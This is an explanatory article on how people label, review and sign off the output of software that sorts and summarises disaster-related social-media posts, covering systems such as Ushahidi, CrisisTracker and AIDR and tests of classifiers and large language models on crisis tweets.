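# Human oversight of automated systems that sort and summarise social-media posts during disasters

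## What do these systems do, and where do people come in?

A crisis-information system is software that collects social-media posts about an emergency and filters, classifies or summarises them for responders or the public. Emergency managers, aid agencies and volunteer groups have used these systems since the early 2010s in earthquakes, floods, storms and wars. People in a disaster area post about flooded roads, collapsed buildings and missing relatives, often before officials arrive, but these reports are mixed with so many more prayers, jokes, news links and copies that people need software to find them. *Tapping into Social Media in Crisis* (Lewis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 355 recent papers, identifies the San Diego firestorm of 2007 as probably the first disaster in which people reported local conditions on Twitter.

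People choose the search terms for these systems, show the software examples of damage reports, check its output, and decide whether to send a boat. Writers on the subject call all of this "human in the loop", but the phrase obscures differences between these roles that matter when the software makes a mistake.

### One post, from collection to decision

Take an invented post from a flood: "water rising on our street, grandmother upstairs".

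The system needs an operator to tell it which posts to collect. An operator is any person, paid or volunteer, who sets up or teaches the system, or checks or approves its output, during the event. The operator gives it keywords, an area, or both. *Twitter as a Lifeline* (2016) describes how AIDR, an open-source platform that the UN's humanitarian coordination office has used in several large disasters, lets an operator limit collection to tweets that contain certain words and come from a certain city. The invented post contains neither the word "flood" nor a hashtag, so a search on "flood" would miss it. A search on "water" would catch it, along with many posts about bottled water. A filter by area would catch it only if the phone had attached its position. The operator can watch what comes in and change the terms, but people working on later steps can't recover a post that the system never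 collected, because they never see it.

Next, the software removes or groups duplicates, so that responders read a message only once even if forty neighbours repost it. Programs often find duplicates by comparing wording, so they can wrongly match posts from two families on different streets who write nearly the same sentence. A person who notices the mistake can separate the posts again.

A classifier then assigns each remaining post to a category such as damage, need or irrelevant. The post about the grandmother belongs under need, even though it doesn't ask for help. People may have labelled the examples the classifier learned from, and a person may also correct its answer on this post. Most research has gone into this step. Of the 292 systems that Lewis and colleagues counted, 202 classify posts, while 11 work on location and 11 on summaries.

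Finding the location is harder, because the post says "our street" without naming it. Software can look for place names in the text or coordinates attached to the post, but this post has neither. A volunteer can read the account's earlier posts, study a photograph or ask the writer. Until someone identifies the street, responders can add the post to a count of people in trouble, but they can't send a boat.

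The system may then condense several hundred posts into a short summary, such as "Residents in the eastern districts report rising water and people stranded on upper floors." That sentence would be accurate but would omit the grandmother. An editor can compare the summary with the original posts and restore any details responders need. The summary may then go into a situation report, a dated and attributed document that sets out needs, actions, gaps and key figures for the people coordinating the response.

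In the last step, a duty officer reads the summary or the post and decides whether to send a boat, ask a local team to look, or do nothing.

### Labelling, review and sign-off

Labelling means assigning a category to a post by hand to train or test a classifier. The labeller judges the post and need not see the system's output. If a volunteer labels a similar post from an hour earlier as a need, her label, along with hundreds of others, slightly shifts the classifier's later output. She may never find out what the system did with the post about the grandmother. Labels also remain available after the event. CrisisNLP's *Resources for Research on Crisis Informatics Topics*, a public repository, holds labelled tweets from disasters since the Joplin tornado of 2011, some labelled by category and some for the place names in them.

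In review, a person checks an individual output and can correct it. For example, a volunteer might look through the posts marked irrelevant, find the one about the grandmother and move it to the right category. In sign-off, a person approves a report, alert or action before it takes effect, as the duty officer does before the boat is sent.

Labelling posts trains a system but does not by itself provide oversight. A team could carefully label ten thousand posts, then publish the classifier's output on a public map without checking it, and the system would still count as having humans in the loop. Review can also leave gaps, because reviewers may check only a sample of posts or only those the software ranks highest. The rest go forward unchecked unless someone has to approve them later.

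The engineering literature divides these roles differently. Imran, Lykourentzou and colleagues (2013), in *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems*, list four things people can do inside such a system: give input to other components, correct an output, validate that a component worked as expected, and train the automated parts. Correcting and validating are review, training is labelling, and nothing in the list corresponds to sign-off. The paper also describes a system in which people correct the software's sorting of names in a text, and their corrections become training examples. These reviewers are also labellers, but only because the designers show them the software's answer first.

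### Measuring accuracy

To test a classifier, researchers set aside some posts that people have labelled, run the classifier on them and compare its labels with the people's. Studies often use four measures for this comparison, and an example with ten posts can illustrate all of them.

Suppose people have labelled four of the ten posts as calls for help. The classifier scores each post, and the calls for help rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th, with the highest score first. The operator has set the system to flag the top five.

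- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are right. Three of the five flagged posts are calls for help, so precision is 0.6.
- Recall is the share of the right posts that the system flags. It has flagged three of the four calls, so recall is 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), or about 0.67. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a system cannot earn a high F1 just by flagging everything.
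- AUC is the chance that a random call for help scores above a random other post. Four calls and six other posts make 24 pairs, and the call has the higher score in 20 of them, so AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0.

If the grandmother's post is the one in place 7, the system has missed her, because the operator flags only the first five posts. Flagging seven would raise recall to 1.0 and lower precision slightly to 0.57, and someone would have to read two more posts. AUC would stay at 0.83 because it depends only on the order of the posts, so a system with a respectable AUC can still miss a call for help.

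The labellers' mistakes also affect all four figures. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020), which used tweets from hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, accepted a label as true only if a score for agreement among several annotators passed 65%. That filter is sensible, but it can still admit labels that a fair minority of annotators would have disputed, and when a classifier's output differs from such a label, the classifier may be right.

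### The operators, and how they began by hand

Emergency managers run the response of a city, county or state and are accountable for it, so they or their deputies usually give the sign-off. Aid agencies employ information officers, who gather and map information about needs and about which organisation is doing what. Digital volunteers label, map or verify online information during an emergency, often from another continent. *Designing for the Deluge* (Cobb, McCarthy and colleagues, 2014) describes how they filter and process social-media data so that others can use it. *Process Workflow in Crowdsourced Digital Disaster Responses*, a study of fifteen operations in thirteen countries by the volunteer group Humanity Road, found that members also scrutinised what they had gathered until they were confident enough to pass it on. In the United States, some volunteers come from Community Emergency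 Response Teams, local groups trained in basic skills such as first aid and light search and rescue. These volunteers may know the streets that the posts mention.

Much of this began in Haiti, without a classifier. On 12 January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 killed more than 230,000 people there, according to *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010), a report for the United States Institute of Peace. Within hours students at Tufts University in Boston had a live map running on Ushahidi, free software that Kenyans had first used in 2008 to report violence after an election. Meier, who directed crisis mapping at Ushahidi, writes in *New information technologies and their impact on the humanitarian sector* (2011) that the volunteers started with online sources such as Facebook and Twitter. Within days, he says, anyone in Haiti could text a need and a location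 to the number 4636. About 1,200 members of the Haitian diaspora, living in 49 countries, translated some 80,000 of these messages. Only about 1,500, the most urgent, went on to the students' map. Lewis and colleagues put the peak inflow of texts in Haiti above 5,000 an hour. At that rate 80,000 messages would have arrived in sixteen hours, so if the figure is right, the surge was short.

People did all the searching, translating, categorising, locating and choosing, work that software would later share. Lambert (2020), who took part, recalls that many of the hundreds of volunteers had never worked on a technology project and that there was little time at first to train anyone. USIP names verifying and triaging the reports as the main challenges.

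It is harder to establish how much the map helped. Meier quotes an email from the US Marine Corps that credits it with saving lives every day, but he also reports that humanitarian organisations did not know how to use it and worried about its reliability. Responders also received translated messages directly rather than through the map, which makes it difficult to say what the map itself added. The project commissioned an outside assessment, and Morrow, Mock and colleagues (2011) covered the first two weeks, 12 to 26 January, in *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project*. They set out to judge the work's effectiveness, efficiency and relevance by asking how well the students had run the deployment, how widely organisations had used the map, and whether a deployment of this kind met real needs in Haiti.

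After this improvised start, Ushahidi and other mappers worked out protocols with established aid groups, as Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Open Source for Humanitarian Action* recounts. Ushahidi also helped set up the Standby Task Force, a separate, standing community of trained volunteers who could start before a larger crowd gathered. Meier, one of its founders, counted more than 800 members in over 80 countries. They work in about a dozen teams, which follow the steps above fairly closely: one monitors media, one finds coordinates, one verifies and one writes up the analysis. An organisation that wants their help must be able to respond on the ground, show that it needs the map, set an end date (normally within two weeks) and report back on how the map informs its decisions.

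On 1 March 2011 the UN's coordination office, which had no information officers in Libya, asked the volunteer Task Force for help. The volunteers stayed for four weeks instead of two, searching for reports, locating them on a map and verifying them. The UN approved the plan for a public version of the map, which ran 24 hours behind the private one because an informant could face reprisals. UN staff said that the work had cut their information overload. The volunteers handled labelling and review but could not see the sign-off, and the Task Force never obtained details of which decisions the map had influenced.

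### Backlogs, and the move to clusters

Imran and colleagues found that a person takes between 7 and 13 seconds to label a tweet, or roughly 400 labels an hour. That rate is best read as a ceiling, because translating, locating or verifying a post takes longer than picking a category. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the inflow peaked at 16,000 tweets a minute. Five hundred volunteers could handle about 1,100 a minute, which is consistent with three people labelling each tweet, since crowdsourcing projects commonly give each item to several workers to guard against error. On the same assumption, keeping up with Sandy's peak would have taken more than 7,000 people labelling without a break. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (2025), a review of the field, lists annotation fatigue among the drawbacks of relying on continuous crowd labelling.

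When posts arrive faster than a system can process them, it can drop some or make them wait. Either way, someone who needs help may get it late or not at all. Imran and colleagues describe a solution in which software filters or groups the posts first, so that people don't have to handle every one.

CrisisTracker was an early system built on grouping. It followed sets of keywords on Twitter and gathered tweets with similar wording into "stories", so that a volunteer handled one story instead of several hundred near-copies. *CrisisTracker* (2013) reports that in an eight-day trial on the Syrian civil war in 2012, the system took in an average of 446,000 tweets a day, and 48 domain experts and volunteer curators used it and gave feedback. The screen listed each story with its first tweet and the time it appeared. According to iRevolutions' *CrisisTracker* (2012), a blog post from that summer,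 users could hide or remove irrelevant stories and could add a place and a category to a story. Users were therefore reviewing the system's output and doing some of the locating and sorting that volunteers had done in Haiti.

The system saved a lot of labour. Rogstadius, one of its developers, estimates in *CrisisTracker* that 10 to 100 curators each giving half an hour a day could keep up with the Syrian stream, which is 5 to 50 hours of work daily. At 400 labels an hour, reading all 446,000 tweets once would take about 1,100 hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, since the curators annotated only the important stories. But Rogstadius gives a sound reason for the saving, which is that the work grows with the number of separate events rather than the number of people posting about them. One incident commander who tried the system thought it could bring news of an event in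 two to three hours instead of six to eight.

Grouping also changes which posts people see. Users could rank stories by size, based on how many tweets and Twitter users had mentioned them. iRevolutions recommends this as a defence against spammers, and it probably is one. But a single post about a grandmother upstairs, which nobody has repeated, becomes its own story and ranks far below a bridge collapse that thousands of people mention. A curator with half an hour to spare would probably not reach it.

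Even this much manual work was too much to sustain in disasters that last months or years, so Rogstadius and his colleagues began to build a version that would learn from human examples how to annotate messages.

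## Why did each new disaster need fresh human labels?

The version of CrisisTracker that learned from human examples got its classifiers from AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response), which the Qatar Computing Research Institute developed in 2013 with the UN's humanitarian coordination office. AIDR's developers had users collect new labels in every disaster, rather than giving them a classifier already trained on past ones, because in their tests a classifier trained on one storm did little better than guessing on the next. Those tests date from 2013 and 2014 and used software that mostly counted words. Later work has qualified the result but not overturned it.

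### How AIDR worked

*AIDR* (Imran, Castillo and colleagues, 2014) describes a platform for people who know nothing about machine learning. A user set up the collection by keyword or region, then chose categories such as "needs", "damage" and "other", either by picking an existing list or by writing a new one that defined each category. AIDR trained a separate classifier for each list, so different agencies could sort the same tweets to suit their own work. A roads department, for example, has little use for reports of food shortages.

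AIDR drew a sample of the incoming tweets for people to label. According to iRevolutions' *AIDR* (2013), a blog post by one of the developers, users could label the tweets themselves, share a link with colleagues or open the page to the public. Each labeller saw one tweet at a time, with the possible categories and their definitions.

Imran and colleagues explain in *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems* how the labels were then used to train classifiers. AIDR kept a fifth of the labels for testing and trained on the rest. It built a new classifier after every 50 training labels and showed the user the latest test score. Each classifier was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the category. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks to a tweet, mostly for whether it contains a certain word or pair of neighbouring words.

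The newest classifier sorted the rest of the stream and gave each tweet a probability of belonging to the category it was assigned. A user could, for instance, display only tweets that scored at least 90% for needs. Sampling and labelling continued, so the classifier kept changing during the event.

People's role in this loop was to label tweets. The developers deliberately let tweets pass from collection to output without waiting for a person, so that a shortage of volunteers would not delay them. Users could read and check the sorted tweets, but AIDR did not require review or sign-off. When tweets came in faster than the software could handle, it dropped some of them. In a simulation it kept up with 500 tweets a second, nearly twice Hurricane Sandy's peak. Imran and colleagues thought losses above that rate were acceptable because so many tweets repeat others, though no other tweet would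 replace a call for help that was posted only once.

### The first trial, in Pakistan

An earthquake struck the south of Pakistan on 24 September 2013. The next evening, at the UN's request, the developers set AIDR to collect tweets with five hashtags, including #Pakistan and #earthquake. Volunteers from the Standby Task Force labelled about 1,000 tweets in roughly six hours. They marked about 200 as informative, meaning that the tweets reported such things as damage, casualties, or donations offered or needed. AIDR used the volunteers' labels to train a classifier with an AUC of up to 0.80.

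Six hours is a long time to label 1,000 tweets. If each person labels 400 tweets an hour and three people label every tweet, the work takes seven and a half person-hours, so four people could in principle finish in about two hours. Finding volunteers and getting them started probably took up much of the remaining time.

An iRevolutions (2013) post published during the response gives a more modest account. It reports that there were just over 130 useful labels and that the team never ran the classifier on incoming tweets, because AIDR worked on a live stream and the team's tweets were in an archived file. By that account, the 0.80 measures the classifier's performance on labelled tweets, and nobody used the classifier to sort tweets for responders.

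The volunteers also tried to train classifiers for needs and for infrastructure damage, but they could not find the roughly 20 examples that each one needed. The earthquake had hit a remote area where few people used social media, so hardly anyone there was tweeting about what they needed. In a parallel exercise, 109 people used MicroMappers, a tool that gives volunteers one item at a time to tag, to go through just over 30,000 tweets in about 40 hours. They marked 177 as showing needs or damage, but the Task Force reviewed these and found none that anyone could act on. More labelling could not have made up for the lack of posts from the area, although the team had also made the problem worse by searching on very general hashtags and not removing retweets, which probably made up two-thirds of the data.

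### Moving a classifier to the next storm

*Practical Extraction of Disaster-Relevant Information from Social Media* (Imran, Elbassuoni and colleagues, 2013) gave an early sign that old labels would not be enough. The researchers trained software to copy the useful phrase out of a tweet, such as the name of a closed bridge. Trained on tweets from Hurricane Sandy, which hit the northeastern United States in 2012, the software found a phrase in 41% of the other Sandy tweets where people had found one. Trained on tweets from the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, it found a phrase in only 11% of Sandy tweets. The phrases it found still overlapped with the human answer about as often, just under 80% of the time. So the software mostly failed by missing information, the failure users are least likely to notice. Adding 61 labelled Sandy tweets to the Joplin examples nearly doubled the rate, to 21%.

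A year later Imran, Castillo and colleagues (2014), in *Coordinating Human and Machine Intelligence to Classify Microblog Communications in Crises*, ran a larger test on classifiers. They used tweets from Joplin, from Sandy and from the tornado that struck Moore, Oklahoma, in 2013. Paid workers labelled 5,000 tweets from each of the first two storms and 4,000 from Oklahoma. They marked a tweet as informative if it could help people understand the situation, and a label counted only if three workers agreed on it. The researchers then trained a classifier on one storm and tested it on another:

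- Joplin to Sandy: AUC 0.52
- Joplin to Oklahoma: AUC 0.56
- Sandy to Oklahoma: AUC 0.53

All three scores are barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The score was only 0.56 even between two tornadoes that struck neighbouring states two years apart. Classifiers that learned from just 500 Sandy tweets, rather than 5,000 from a different storm, scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on other tweets from the same stage of Sandy.

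This evidence has some gaps. Imran and colleagues describe the design as training on two disasters and testing on the third, but each of the three scores they give is for a single pair of disasters, so it remains unclear whether training on Joplin and Sandy together would have helped in Oklahoma. The three collections also came from different searches. The Joplin tweets all carried one hashtag, while the Oklahoma tweets matched any of 38 keywords, so some of the difference between the storms may come from the searches. The evidence covers only three storms in one country, with tweets mostly in English.

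### Why old labels failed

The most obvious reason is that vocabulary changes from one disaster to the next. The classifiers in the 2014 test used the 500 words and word pairs that best separated informative tweets from the others in the training data. After a tornado in Joplin, many of those would be the names of local streets, hospitals and relief groups, which hardly anyone would mention in New York. People also describe the same trouble in different ordinary words. The invented post from the flood, "water rising on our street, grandmother upstairs", shares only the word "our" with "river now at our front door, mum can't use the stairs", so a program that counts words cannot detect that the two families are in the same trouble.

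Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, measured how much event-specific words matter. They used BERT, a neural language model that has learned from large amounts of ordinary text which words occur in similar contexts. They trained it on earlier disasters and tested it on later ones in three collections of labelled tweets. Its F1, averaged so that rare categories count as much as common ones, was 68.6, 51.8 and 50.4 out of 100. When they randomly hid names, hashtags and numbers during training, to make the model rely on the rest of the sentence, the scores rose to 69.1, 54.4 and 52.7. A more elaborate method added about two more points. Names and hashtags were evidently misleading the model, but hiding them helped only a little. The study didn't test a model trained on labels from the new events, so it's unclear how much of the remaining error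 comes from the change of disaster and how much from the difficulty of the categories.

The mix of posts also changes between disasters. In the first stage of the Joplin data, 69% of tweets were informative, against 42% for Sandy. That difference alone can't explain an AUC near 0.5, because AUC does not depend on how common informative tweets are. It matters more that "informative" covered different things in each storm. In the phrase-finding study, 390 of the 507 labelled Joplin tweets were warnings and advice, and 14 were about damaged infrastructure. Of the 595 labelled Sandy tweets, 208 were warnings and advice, and 280 were about damaged infrastructure. Software trained on the Joplin tweets therefore had few examples of the largest category in the Sandy tweets.

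Warnings carried over worst. The software found 2% of them when trained on Joplin, against 39% when trained on Sandy. Donations carried over best, at 36% against 66%. This makes sense because a tornado warning and a notice that bridges are closing share few words, while people ask for volunteers and offer food in much the same way everywhere.

The last reason is that AIDR let users define their own categories, and a new category has no existing labels. If a health agency wants to find people who have run out of insulin, and nobody has labelled tweets for that, people must label some first. They would have to do this even if a classifier trained on one disaster worked just as well on another. New categories cannot have lowered the scores in the 2014 test, which used the same definition of "informative" throughout.

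### When old labels did help

Two years after the storm experiments, researchers at the same institute reported less discouraging results in *Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages* (Imran, Mitra and Srivastava, 2016). They studied five earthquakes and six floods from 2012 to 2015, in countries from Costa Rica to Nepal. They again trained random forests on words and word pairs, this time to sort messages into six categories, such as affected people, infrastructure, and donations. For each disaster, they tried training on one earlier disaster of the same type, on all the earlier ones, and on all the earlier ones plus 70% of the new disaster's own labels. That 70% was about 600 labels for most disasters and nearly 2,000 for Nepal. The table gives the AUC for the seven disasters on which they tried all three.

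| New disaster | One earlier disaster | All earlier disasters | Earlier disasters plus new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala earthquake, 2012 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Bohol earthquake, 2013 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Nepal earthquake, 2015 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Alberta floods, 2013 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Manila floods, 2013 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Colorado floods, 2013 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
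| Sardinia floods, 2013 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

New labels helped every time, but by very different amounts. In Nepal, they turned a nearly useless classifier into a good one. In Colorado, a classifier trained on labels from four earlier floods already had an AUC of 0.94. About 630 new labels raised that by only 0.02, though they raised F1 from 0.76 to 0.83. An emergency manager in Colorado could have started sorting tweets on the first day with the old labels and improved the classifier later.

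Language explains some of the pattern. Nine-tenths of the tweets from an earthquake in Italy were in Italian. Training on them improved results for Guatemala, where people tweeted in Spanish, but made results worse for Bohol, in the Philippines, where most tweets were in English. When the researchers left Italy out, the score for Bohol rose from 0.68 to 0.76. For the Manila floods, training on an earlier Philippine flood alone gave 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the more recent floods in Alberta, because people in both Philippine floods wrote in the same mixture of Tagalog and English. Training on a single earthquake to sort tweets from a flood, or the reverse, gave only 0.55 to 0.69.

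The 2014 rule that every crisis needs its own labels was therefore too strong. But an operator can't easily tell in advance whether the next disaster will resemble Colorado or Nepal. Imran and colleagues recommend trying old labels on a small test set from the new event before relying on them. This is sensible, but it still requires people to label the test set.

Newer models have also given uneven results. Hanny, Schmidt and Resch (2024), in *Active Learning for Identifying Disaster-Related Tweets*, trained a neural language model to decide whether a tweet was related to a disaster, using about 179,000 tweets from past disasters, including machine translations into several languages. Without any new labels, it was right 95% of the time on the 2021 flood in western Germany but only 66% of the time on the 2023 forest fires in Chile. The researchers then added about 220 labels from the two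 events combined. Accuracy on the Chilean fires rose to 80%, compared with 68% when the model was trained on the new labels alone. Accuracy on the German flood rose to 96%, a gain of about two tweets in a test set of 192, and a simple keyword search did equally well there.

Switching to a new disaster may still reduce performance more on tasks that depend on finer distinctions. *STAGE* (2026) covers the task of linking a tweet that reports a cause to another that reports its effect. BERT scored 0.626 on Hurricane Harvey after training on Harvey and 0.508 after training on wildfires, on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Researchers also continue to design methods that use fresh labels, though far fewer of them. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) starts with 5 to 50 labelled tweets per category from the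 current disaster.

### Duplicates

If each disaster needs new labels, volunteers should not waste effort labelling near-identical tweets. Imran and colleagues cite an analysis of five Twitter collections in which 60 to 75% of tweets were copies or near-copies of others. In their engineering paper, AIDR needed about 1,000 labels to reach an AUC of 0.70 on the Joplin tweets, but only about half as many when it first removed duplicates from the sample.

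To find duplicates, AIDR stripped out the marks of a retweet, replaced links with a placeholder and compared the words of each tweet with those of the last 50. It divided the number of words two tweets shared by the number of distinct words in both together, and treated the new tweet as a duplicate if the result was above 0.5. For example, the invented tweets "trapped on roof at 12 oak street please help" and "trapped on roof at 40 elm street please help" share 7 of 11 distinct words, which gives 0.64, so AIDR would not show the second to a labeller. This does no harm at the labelling stage, since a labeller learns nothing new from the second address and the classifier still sorts the tweet.

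Duplicates also make a classifier look better than it is. If one copy of a tweet is in the training data and another is in the test data, the classifier labels the test copy correctly because it was trained on the other. Imran and colleagues measured this by having workers label 5,000 Sandy tweets with duplicates left in and 5,000 with duplicates removed. With 500 training labels from the days when the storm hit, AUC was 0.80 with duplicates and 0.72 without. The gap was 0.06 in the later stages and 0.01 before the storm hit. The two samples contained different tweets, so some of the gap may be chance, but AUC was higher with duplicates in every comparison.

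The lower figure is the better guide for an emergency manager, who cares about the next new report. The higher figure is still partly valid, because a real stream is full of copies and the classifier would sort them correctly. The same caution applies to the scores of 0.95 and above in the 2016 study. Its description of how the researchers prepared the tweets mentions removing links and user names but not duplicates, so copies may have raised the results for disasters whose own labels went into training.

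### Letting the classifier choose

Active learning is another way to reduce the number of labels needed. The system sends people the tweets with scores closest to the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose a classifier gives three tweets probabilities of 0.97, 0.51 and 0.04 of being informative. The system would send the second tweet, because labels on the other two would probably just confirm the classifier's predictions. Labelling the second settles an uncertain case and may settle many similar ones.

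To test this, Imran and colleagues fed labelled tweets into AIDR in the order they were posted and retrained the classifier after every 20 labels. They compared active learning with random selection on all three storms. Active learning reached a stable score with fewer labels, "but not by a large margin", and AUC passed 0.75 after about 600 labels. At 400 labels an hour, that takes one person an hour and a half, or four and a half person-hours if three people label each tweet. This is very little work compared with reading everything at Sandy's peak, which would have taken thousands of people.

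The figure of 600 labels is not a fixed requirement, though. In their engineering paper, Imran and colleagues tested AIDR on the Joplin tweets and found no significant gain from active learning while the stream was running. With a fixed test set, they got an AUC of 0.66 from about 200 actively chosen labels and 0.64 from about 270 random ones, and needed 2,600 labels to reach 0.76. That is more than four times the 600 labels that gave about the same score in the other test, although largely the same group ran both tests and the data came partly from the same storm. Differences in how they set up the test sets may explain the gap. They estimate that 500 volunteers could produce 2,600 labels in about three minutes, and suggest calling them back for another three minutes every few hours. Getting 500 people to turn up at the same moment is presumably harder than the labelling.

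Later evidence for active learning is no stronger. Hanny and colleagues used a version that picks a varied set of tweets from the stream instead of borderline cases. They did not compare it with labelling the same number of random tweets, so the improvement in Chile supports the use of fresh labels but doesn't show whether the method of choosing them mattered. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared four selection methods with random selection, and none was reliably better. Its data were hate speech on TikTok, where posts may vary in different ways from posts about a flood. An operator probably loses little by labelling a random sample with duplicates removed.

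### When to label

A team with a limited number of labels can use them all at the start or save some for later. Early labels give a better classifier when responders need it most. But they become less useful as the disaster goes on, because what people post changes and the range of things that belong in a category can change too.

Imran and colleagues divided each storm into stages and compared three labelling schedules, each using 1,500 labels over three stages. "All at once" collects every label in the first stage. "Cumulative" collects 500 in each stage and keeps them all. "Independent" also collects 500 in each stage but discards the older ones. The number of labels used to train the classifier at each stage is as follows.

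| Schedule | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Cumulative | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Independent | 500 | 500 | 500 |

For informative tweets, labelling all at once worked best in all three storms, even when the researchers halved the training data. This is expected in the first two stages, because labelling all at once gives the classifier more examples to learn from. By the third stage, the cumulative schedule has just as many labels, and more recent ones, so it should have done better if the early labels had become outdated. The researchers saw no sign that they had. The independent schedule is a poor test of whether newer labels help, because it always has fewer labels by the end, and its low scores may reflect only that.

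The result was different when the researchers trained a classifier to pick out, from the informative tweets, those about goods or services that people could donate, including volunteer work. In Joplin and Oklahoma, a classifier trained only on labels from the first stage soon lost accuracy, and the cumulative schedule did better. In Sandy, labelling all at once was impossible because fewer than 5% of the donation tweets came in the early stages, too few to train a reliable classifier.

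The difference comes from how broad the categories are. "Informative" covers warnings before a storm, damage during it and relief work afterwards, so a large early sample gives the classifier many ways to recognise informative posts, some of which still work when the topics change. "Donation" is narrow, and posts about it come late. People start asking for blankets and organising food trucks once they know what the storm has destroyed, and the words they use depend on what that was. Early labels therefore include either few donation posts or ones that don't match later needs. A team that wants to find several kinds of post would do best to label heavily at the start for the broad category and keep some volunteers back for needs that emerge later.

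The experiment is less helpful on how soon "the start" is. Its first stage lasted two or three days, and for Sandy it fell before the hurricane struck. None of the schedules covers the first hours after an earthquake, when there are no labels and volunteers are still signing in. Nor did the researchers follow an event for months, as in the Syrian war that had defeated CrisisTracker's curators. They expected drift to depend on the categories and the length of time, and left longer periods to later work. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026), which trains models to judge damage from pictures and text, likewise predicts that a system in use would need regular updates with new human feedback, but it does not test its models over time.

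## Have large language models removed the need for labels at each event?

A team can now sort posts from a new disaster without labelling any first, but it still needs labels to measure how well the sorting works. A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that can classify or summarise posts from written instructions without labelled examples, a method researchers call zero-shot. The older way to avoid labelling at each event is to train one classifier on labelled posts from many past disasters. Both methods do fairly well on published benchmarks, but their performance on a new disaster is less clear because most of the tests use tweets from 2019 or earlier, and many put tweets from the same disaster in both the training data and the test data.

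### Pooling labels from past disasters

The classifiers in the 2014 storm experiments each learned from one disaster. A classifier trained on dozens is less likely to rely on the street names of one town. To allow such training, Alam, Sajjad and colleagues (2021) merged eight collections of labelled tweets into *CrisisBench* and removed copies and near-copies. The collections used different categories, so experts matched them by hand, moving "building damaged", for instance, into "infrastructure and utilities damage". The benchmark for sorting posts by type has about 87,500 English tweets in eleven categories.

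For *HumAID*, Alam, Qazi and colleagues (2021) instead paid workers to label about 77,000 new tweets under a single scheme. The tweets came from a pool of 24 million about 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019. The workers put each tweet into one category, such as "injured or dead people", "requests or urgent needs" or the catch-all "other relevant information". Most of the LLM tests below use HumAID.

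The best model that Alam, Sajjad and their co-authors tried on CrisisBench was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, which reached an F1 of 0.87 when each category counted in proportion to its size. *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (Jiang and Radenkovic, 2026) reports 0.83 for a classifier that uses only words and pairs of words and trains in about four seconds on a laptop. Its macro-F1, which counts all categories equally, was 0.66. More than half the tweets are "not humanitarian", and the classifier classified those far better (0.91) than tweets about response efforts (0.32).

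It also scored 0.88 on requests for help, which probably overstates how well it identifies them. Of the 7,004 requests in CrisisBench, 6,532 come from one of the eight collections, and requests make up nearly nine in ten of the tweets from that collection that CrisisBench sorts by type. A classifier could score well by recognising how messages in that collection are worded. On HumAID, requests are among the hardest categories to classify.

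Neither of these tests held out whole disasters. Jiang and Radenkovic point out that the disasters in their test data also appear in the training data, so their scores apply to new tweets from the same disasters. A comparison between two of the original collections is more useful. CrisisLex covers disasters from 2012 and 2013, and CrisisNLP covers mostly later ones, up to 2015. RoBERTa trained on CrisisLex to pick out informative tweets scored 0.94 on other CrisisLex tweets and 0.69 on CrisisNLP. Some of that drop may be because the two teams defined "informative" differently. When Alam and colleagues trained on all eight collections, the CrisisNLP score rose to 0.83, but the training data then included CrisisNLP tweets.

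Training on the same type of disaster helped only slightly. Jiang and Radenkovic trained a second classifier on tropical cyclones alone, which raised macro-F1 on cyclone tweets from 0.53 to 0.55. This classifier used a quarter of the training tweets, but again the same storms appeared in both the training and test data.

### Sorting from instructions alone

In the zero-shot method, the operator writes a list of categories with a sentence defining each. A program combines the list with one tweet, prompts the model to answer with the name of one category, and repeats this for every tweet. The operator can change the categories by editing the list, so the health agency looking for people without insulin could add its category in a minute without labelling any tweets first.

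In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested six large language models (LLMs) on 15,160 HumAID tweets. Without labelled examples, GPT-4o did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.78 for an earlier RoBERTa model trained on HumAID's labels. The comparison slightly favours the LLMs, because Imran and colleagues left the category "other relevant information", which is especially hard for models to classify, out of the LLMs' test. Adding labelled examples to the instructions didn't help much, and with ten per category GPT-4o's score fell to 0.74.

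McDaniel, Scheele and Liu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Classification of Crisis Tweets Using Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, found a similar gap on CrisisBench. GPT-4o scored 0.83 at identifying informative tweets, while RoBERTa trained on the benchmark scored 0.88. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lower than GPT-4o. Scores varied so much between the original collections combined in CrisisBench that McDaniel and colleagues questioned the quality of some labels.

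*LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* has the most useful test for an operator because it shows roughly how many local labels an LLM can replace. For each of ten HumAID disasters, the researchers trained a small model using only labels from that disaster. They then trained small models on the same labels plus GPT-4o's zero-shot answers for the remaining training tweets. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the ten disasters.

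| Human labels per category | Human labels only | Human labels plus GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.517 | 0.619 |
| 25 | 0.563 | 0.631 |
| 50 | 0.606 | 0.645 |

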